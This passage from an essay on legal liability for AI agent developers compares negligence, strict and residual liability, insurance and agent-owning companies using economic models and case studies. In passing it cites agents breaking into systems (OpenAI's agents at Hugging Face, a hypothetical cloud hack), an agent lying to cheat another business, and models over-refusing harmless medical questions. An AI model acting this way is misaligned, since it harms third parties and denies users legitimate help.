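The improvement therefore pays for itself once the developer supplies at least 60 per cent of those cars.

A developer that supplied both sides could also correct how much they travel. It could charge A $750, the full cost to society, for another 1,000 miles in the cheaper car, and charge B on the same basis. These fees would bring in twice what the developer paid in damages, but it could return the excess through lower purchase prices. The developer would then fill the role that Shavell gives to the state, and victims would still receive compensation.

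Competition could undo this arrangement. Once A has a safer car, B has fewer collisions too, so another developer could offer B a lower fee. If B left, the first developer would lose half the benefit of improving A's car. The arrangement therefore lasts only if customers can't easily leave, but then the developer may charge so much that some operators keep using less safe methods.

Liability may also add little if customers understand the risk. Even without liability, A's safer car would save each user $625 of their own losses, and a sole supplier could charge both users for the improvement. Liability matters more when customers can't judge an agent's safety.

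Even a sole supplier controls only the agent's design, while the operators decide what their agents can access. Two agents from different firms may also run on the same underlying model, but the model's developer would bear both losses only if liability extended beyond the firms that built the agents.

Paying damages to the state would encourage too much spending on safety in this case, as it would for neighbours who can agree on precautions. A safer car for A would save the developer $1,250 in payments to the state. It would also save the developer's two customers $1,250 of their own losses, and the developer could charge them for that saving. The developer might then spend up to $2,500 on a precaution worth $1,250.

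### Making the developer pay when nobody else was careless

In *Liability for Robots*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi proposed that the manufacturer pay for an accident when neither the operator nor the victim was careless. They call this rule manufacturer residual liability, and their second paper models how it affects manufacturers' research. In the model, courts can see whether operators and victims took due care, but cannot tell how much research a manufacturer should have done.

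Let r be the manufacturer's spending on research. The expected loss is K/r, where K depends on how much the operator and victim do, how careful they are and how bad an accident would be. The best amount of research minimises

r + K/r,

which gives r = √K. If K is 10,000, spending 100 leaves an expected loss of 100, for a total of 200. Spending either 50 or 200 would bring the total to 250. If careful operators and victims bore the loss between them, the manufacturer would save no damages by doing research. Under residual liability it pays the whole remaining loss, so it spends 100.

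Guerra and colleagues argue that this works even if customers can't recognise a safe robot, because the manufacturer's expected liability raises the price of a dangerous one. That would solve the problem in the third row of the table above. But a developer also has to recover its research costs. If it has few customers, the price of each agent may rise by more than the research saves in liability, so the safest agent won't always be the cheapest.

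A usage fee can restrain operators, but a victim who doesn't pay it still does too much of the risky activity, as the ice-cream maker does with its extra stock. Guerra and colleagues accept this because they think manufacturers' research and operators' activity usually matter more than the victim's activity. They concede that another rule could be better where the victim's activity is the main source of risk.

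The rule would also change who gathers evidence. A manufacturer could avoid paying by showing that the operator was careless, so it would have good reason to build detailed logs into its product. It can usually interpret those logs better than a victim can. But it would also gain from logs that made the operator look careless, so courts would need some way to check the logs' accuracy.

Developers would also have reason to update or withdraw old agents, because they would keep paying for the accidents those agents cause. This is easy when an agent runs on the developer's own servers, but much harder when anyone can download the model, because the developer can't recall the copies.

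In IMDA's hypothetical case, an assistant hacked a cloud provider even though everyone may have taken reasonable care. Residual liability would let the provider sue the developer. It is less useful when two autonomous agents damage both operators. Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that their rule becomes ordinary manufacturer strict liability if both sides use fully automated robots, and in their model only one party suffers a loss. If different firms developed the agents and each operator loses $40,000, each developer pays for one loss and ignores the other, which brings back the weak incentive in Shavell's case.

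### How liability affects investment and adoption

Safety research prevents harm only once operators adopt the safer agent. *Car accidents in the age of robots* (De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues, 2021) models research and adoption together. In the model, a single manufacturer sells self-driving cars that compete with ordinary ones, and accidents harm only people outside the cars. The manufacturer can invest to reduce the cost of its later precautions, such as software updates. Drivers differ in how burdensome they find careful driving.

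In one economic model, a manufacturer that is liable only for negligence always invests too little in developing safer technology. Suppose its current technology requires $40 million of precautions a year and leaves $60 million of expected harm. A new technology would require $30 million of precautions and leave $20 million of harm, so society would gain $50 million a year. Under strict liability, the manufacturer would save the full $50 million because it pays for the harm as well as the precautions. Under negligence, it already owes nothing for the harm if it takes due care, so it would save only the $10 million in precautions. If courts responded to the new technology by requiring $45 million of precautions, the manufacturer would spend $5 million a year more than it did before inventing it.

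In the model, strict liability leads to the right investment, with one exception. If the new technology would attract a second group of drivers, the manufacturer could win them over only by lowering its price for everyone. It would then keep only part of the benefit and might not invest.

A negligence rule also slows adoption. Human drivers can already avoid liability by driving carefully, so switching to a self-driving car only saves them that effort. Under strict liability, switching also frees them from paying for accidents that happen despite their care. If the law applied strict liability to human drivers but negligence to the manufacturer, too many drivers would switch. Businesses could likewise switch to AI agents too often if they had to pay for employees' mistakes but not for those of a carefully built agent.

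De Chiara and colleagues recommend strict liability while the technology is developing and negligence once it matures, because negligence gives victims more reason to protect themselves. Their recommendation is less persuasive for claims between operators, because the operator that is harmed can often prevent the harm from the start. De Chiara and colleagues also find that users travel as much as possible when the manufacturer pays for accidents. Shavell, like Guerra and colleagues, avoids this result by assuming that manufacturers charge for usage.

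*Autonomous vehicles policy and safety investment* (Dawid, Di and colleagues, 2023) also assumes a single manufacturer of self-driving cars, but varies the share of the damage that the law makes it pay. The owner is liable for the rest, but doesn't bear all of it because of insurance or limited wealth. A larger share for the manufacturer leads to safer cars but raises their price. Owners value the relief from liability less than it costs the manufacturer, so fewer people buy the cars.

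The best share of the damage for the manufacturer to pay depends on the cost of safety research. If research is cheap, the best share is zero, because the manufacturer already does a lot of research and more liability mainly keeps people in more dangerous cars. If research is expensive, the manufacturer should pay for all the damage, because the extra safety outweighs the lost sales. Between these extremes, the manufacturer should pay for part of it.

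These effects are very small in Dawid and colleagues' simulations, where changing the manufacturer's share of liability alters the number of accidents by less than half a per cent. The simulations use invented figures, not data from real markets. The effects also depend on owners escaping part of their liability. If owners bore all of it, a change in the car's price would exactly offset any change in the manufacturer's share. The way liability is split therefore matters most for operators that have few assets, or whose insurers pay most of the damages.

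Dawid and colleagues identify another reason for developers to spend too little on safety. A good self-driving car can avoid some accidents that human drivers would otherwise cause, which makes ordinary cars safer and more attractive to buyers. Similarly, an agent that notices another agent's mistake protects people who never paid its developer.

### Evidence from other industries

Nobody has tried residual liability in practice, as Guerra and colleagues point out, but there is evidence on how firms respond to liability in general. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Viscusi and Moore compared American manufacturers with different liability costs. Average liability costs increased research spending as a share of sales by 15 per cent, while very high costs reduced it. The comparison can't completely separate the effect of liability from the effects of other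 differences between firms.

Galasso and Luo had a clearer before-and-after comparison in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). In the early 1990s, patients sued DuPont, a chemical company that had supplied material for defective jaw implants, after the implants' maker went bankrupt. Large suppliers then became reluctant to sell to implant makers. Galasso and Luo found that implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to patents on other medical technologies. The suppliers' own innovation did not noticeably change.

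A large AI developer whose model runs inside many small firms' agents is in a position similar to DuPont's. If victims could always sue the developer, it might refuse to serve small firms in risky businesses. But DuPont earned very little from implants, so it lost little by leaving the market. AI developers would find it much harder to give up selling models. Patent counts also don't show how many of the missing implants would have been safe.

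Liability can encourage innovation when it falls on a product's buyers. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found fewer patents on medical devices after American states limited healthcare providers' liability. A likely reason is that doctors who expect to pay for mistakes want equipment that prevents them. Operators that expect to pay for their agents' mistakes may create similar demand for safer agents.

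These studies suggest that moderate liability can encourage research, and that a sudden, very large risk can drive firms out of a market. They give little indication of how large the risk would have to be to drive out AI developers. They also measure all research, much of which has nothing to do with safety.

### Negligence or strict liability for developers

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main rule for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which most agents run. Ramakrishnan argues mainly that these models benefit many people who never pay for them. A developer that had to pay for every harm, but couldn't charge for every benefit, might withhold useful abilities. Under strict liability, for example, it might make a model refuse questions about safe doses of a medicine because a few users could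 misuse the answers.

Shavell and Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, would use subsidies to reward such benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not stop a developer from restricting the answers that could lead to claims. The government would have to subsidise specific abilities in specific circumstances, which would take a lot of expertise.

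The concern about unpaid benefits is weaker when one operator's agent damages another operator's business. If the wholesaler's agent saves $6,000 a year in electricity, the wholesaler receives that saving and can pay the developer for it. If a developer's customers won't pay enough to cover the cost of the resulting accidents, its product probably costs more than it is worth.

Ramakrishnan would also make negligence easier to prove. If an agent clearly malfunctioned, for example by stealing from someone, a jury could infer without further evidence that its developer had been careless. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had taken reasonable care. This would help the ice-cream maker, which can't easily find out how the wholesaler's agent was built.

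A second change would cover some purely financial losses. Developers would have to take care not to release agents that do things the law would treat as serious wrongs if a person did them. Suppose the wholesaler's agent lies about a power failure so that the ice-cream maker's agent sells its stock for $15,000 too little. The ice-cream maker could recover that loss from the developer of the wholesaler's agent if the developer had been careless. It would probably still recover nothing if the agent had made an honest mistake.

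Negligence also covers agents that a developer never sells. OpenAI was testing its own agents when they broke into Hugging Face, so a rule that covers only products companies sell might not have applied.

The best argument for strict liability is Shavell's point that courts can't set good standards for everything that affects safety. Under strict liability, a developer has reason to take any precaution that costs less than the payments it would avoid, even if courts don't know about that precaution. De Chiara and colleagues' result on investment strengthens this argument, since research is one of the hardest things for a court to judge.

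Weil adds that some failures come from behaviour that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent, so a court can't identify a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model may itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for example, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to use.

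That answer works for a model so dangerous that its developer should not have released it, but not for an agent whose benefits justify its release even though it causes some unpredictable accidents. Under negligence, the victims bear those losses, so looking for ways to prevent them doesn't reduce the damages the developer pays. Presuming fault after a malfunction would shift some of the losses to the developer, but the developer could still avoid liability by showing that it had taken the precautions courts know about.

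Ramakrishnan also warns that any form of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. In the Hugging Face case, the warnings that OpenAI's staff noticed in May and June could become evidence against OpenAI. A company that looks less carefully for risks leaves less such evidence. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or independent experts to check, before an accident happens, how developers investigate and reduce risks.

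The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would combine liability with that kind of supervision. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The florist is clearly a third party in relation to the developer of the wholesaler's agent, and so is an ice-cream maker that uses a different developer's agent. If both firms were customers of the same developer, the developer could argue that their contracts should govern the loss instead. The word "unintended" fits an agent that breaks into a system on its own initiative better than one whose user ordered the break-in, so the provision may avoid some of Ramakrishnan's objections about misuse.

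### When the damage exceeds the developer's assets

A company can't pay more than it has, so it has little financial reason to prevent the part of a loss that exceeds its assets. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster, but the damage would be $1 trillion in one case and $5 trillion in the other. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release.

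Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here because a developer that takes enough care may owe nothing. In a second example, a developer with $5 billion in assets chooses between three safety systems to prevent a $200 billion disaster. The last column of the table adds the price of each system to the developer's expected loss, which is $5 billion multiplied by the chance of losing it.

| Safety system | Price | Chance of disaster | Price plus expected harm to society | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
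|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive system, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one. If a court treated the advanced system as due care, the developer would buy it, because a cost of $50 million with no liability is better than an expected cost of $60 million. This supports Ramakrishnan's argument, provided the developer trusts the court to accept the advanced system as due care. If it thought it had more than a 40 per cent chance of losing even with the advanced system, it would go back to the basic one.

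However, negligence can't get the developer to buy the comprehensive system. If the court required that system, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid an expected cost of $60 million, so it would ignore the standard and buy the basic one. It would buy the comprehensive system only if it had more than $30 billion of assets under negligence, or more than $37.5 billion under strict liability. Negligence helps somewhat, but neither rule is enough when the possible damage is 40 times what the developer owns.

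Weil's *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* proposes adding punitive damages to smaller claims when an accident shows that the developer risked causing much greater harm. The developer would then pay for some of the catastrophic risk while it still had money. This works only if smaller accidents give warning of larger ones and courts can estimate the risk of harm that has not yet occurred.

### One flaw in many copies

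A loss that looks small for each operator can bankrupt a developer if every copy of its agent has the same flaw. Suppose 1,000 operators each use a copy of an agent, and each copy has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing $100,000 of damage. If the accidents are unrelated, about ten happen each year, and the developer faces claims of around $1 million.

Now suppose the accidents have a common cause, such as a faulty update, with a 1 per cent chance each year that all 1,000 agents fail together and cause $100 million of damage. Expected damage is still $1 million a year, but a developer with $20 million in assets could pay only a fifth of the claims, so its expected liability would fall to $200,000 a year. It would therefore not spend $500,000 a year to prevent the shared failure, although it would spend that much to prevent the unrelated accidents.

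This also limits the benefit of having one developer on both sides. A sole supplier has more reason to prevent collisions between its customers' agents, but a flaw in its model can affect all of them at once. Victims would then compete for the supplier's limited assets.

### Insurance for AI agents

Insurance can pay victims when a developer can't, but its effect on safety depends on how the insurer sets the premium. Suppose the developer with 500 customers has insured all of its liability. If the insurer ignores the $600,000 research programme in setting the premium, the developer gains nothing from the research. If the insurer passes on 70 per cent of the $1 million reduction in claims, the developer saves $700,000, which is more than the research costs, and does the research. A policy that leaves the developer to pay part of each claim would also preserve some incentive to spend on safety.

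Insurers have found AI hard to price, partly because one failure can harm many customers at once. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from some business policies. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a single mistake by an AI provider that led to thousands of claims. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, has offered optional general liability clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI.

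An operator whose policy contains such a clause may not be insured for the damage its agent does. The clause gives a wealthy operator a stronger incentive to prevent accidents, because the operator now pays for them itself. It has much less effect on the incentive of a firm with few assets, and it leaves that firm's victims without compensation.

Some insurers have begun selling separate policies for AI. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering cover, developed by Armilla, for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. Armilla assesses a tool before the insurers cover it, so a developer or operator with a poor product may have to improve it first. Such assessments could perform some tasks that courts perform badly, provided they test how an agent behaves towards other people's systems as well as how well it serves its owner.

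Unpredictable uses remain hard to insure. Ramakrishnan notes that American courts have refused to hold makers of sound parts liable for defects in other companies' finished products, partly because nobody could insure against every product that might contain the part. A model that thousands of firms build into their agents raises the same problem. A developer could reduce the problem by restricting risky uses, but this would also exclude some careful operators.

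### Companies that own agents

The law could also give an agent its own legal identity. *How to Count AIs* proposes "algorithmic corporations", human-owned companies through which AI agents could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An injured operator would then have a named defendant with its own assets, even if the operator couldn't tell which copy of a model had acted. Guerra and colleagues also mention electronic legal personhood for robots as one possible setting for their rule.

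Owners of a company with limited liability can usually lose only what they put into it. A wealthy wholesaler could therefore protect the rest of its money by placing its agent in a company with $30,000. Like the wholesaler worth only $30,000 in the earlier example, that company would have no reason to spend $4,000 a year on tests, even under a negligence rule.

In the cold-storage example, suppose the ice-cream maker has its alarm, so that tests reduce the yearly chance of a $100,000 loss from 11 to 5 per cent. Under negligence, the tests remove such a company's liability altogether, so it runs them if it has at least about $36,400 to lose. Under strict liability, the tests reduce its chance of having to pay by only six percentage points, so it runs them only if it has at least about $66,700 to lose. A company with $66,700 could pay only two-thirds of the ice-cream maker's loss.

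A legislature could require each company to hold a minimum amount of money or insurance before it ran an agent. The amount should depend on what the agent can damage, because an agent with access to every cooling unit needs far more cover than one that writes newsletters. The law could also let victims claim from the company's owners if the owners had underfunded it, or from the developer if the company couldn't pay. Without such protections, running an agent through a separate company would make it easier for victims to find someone to sue but harder to collect damages.
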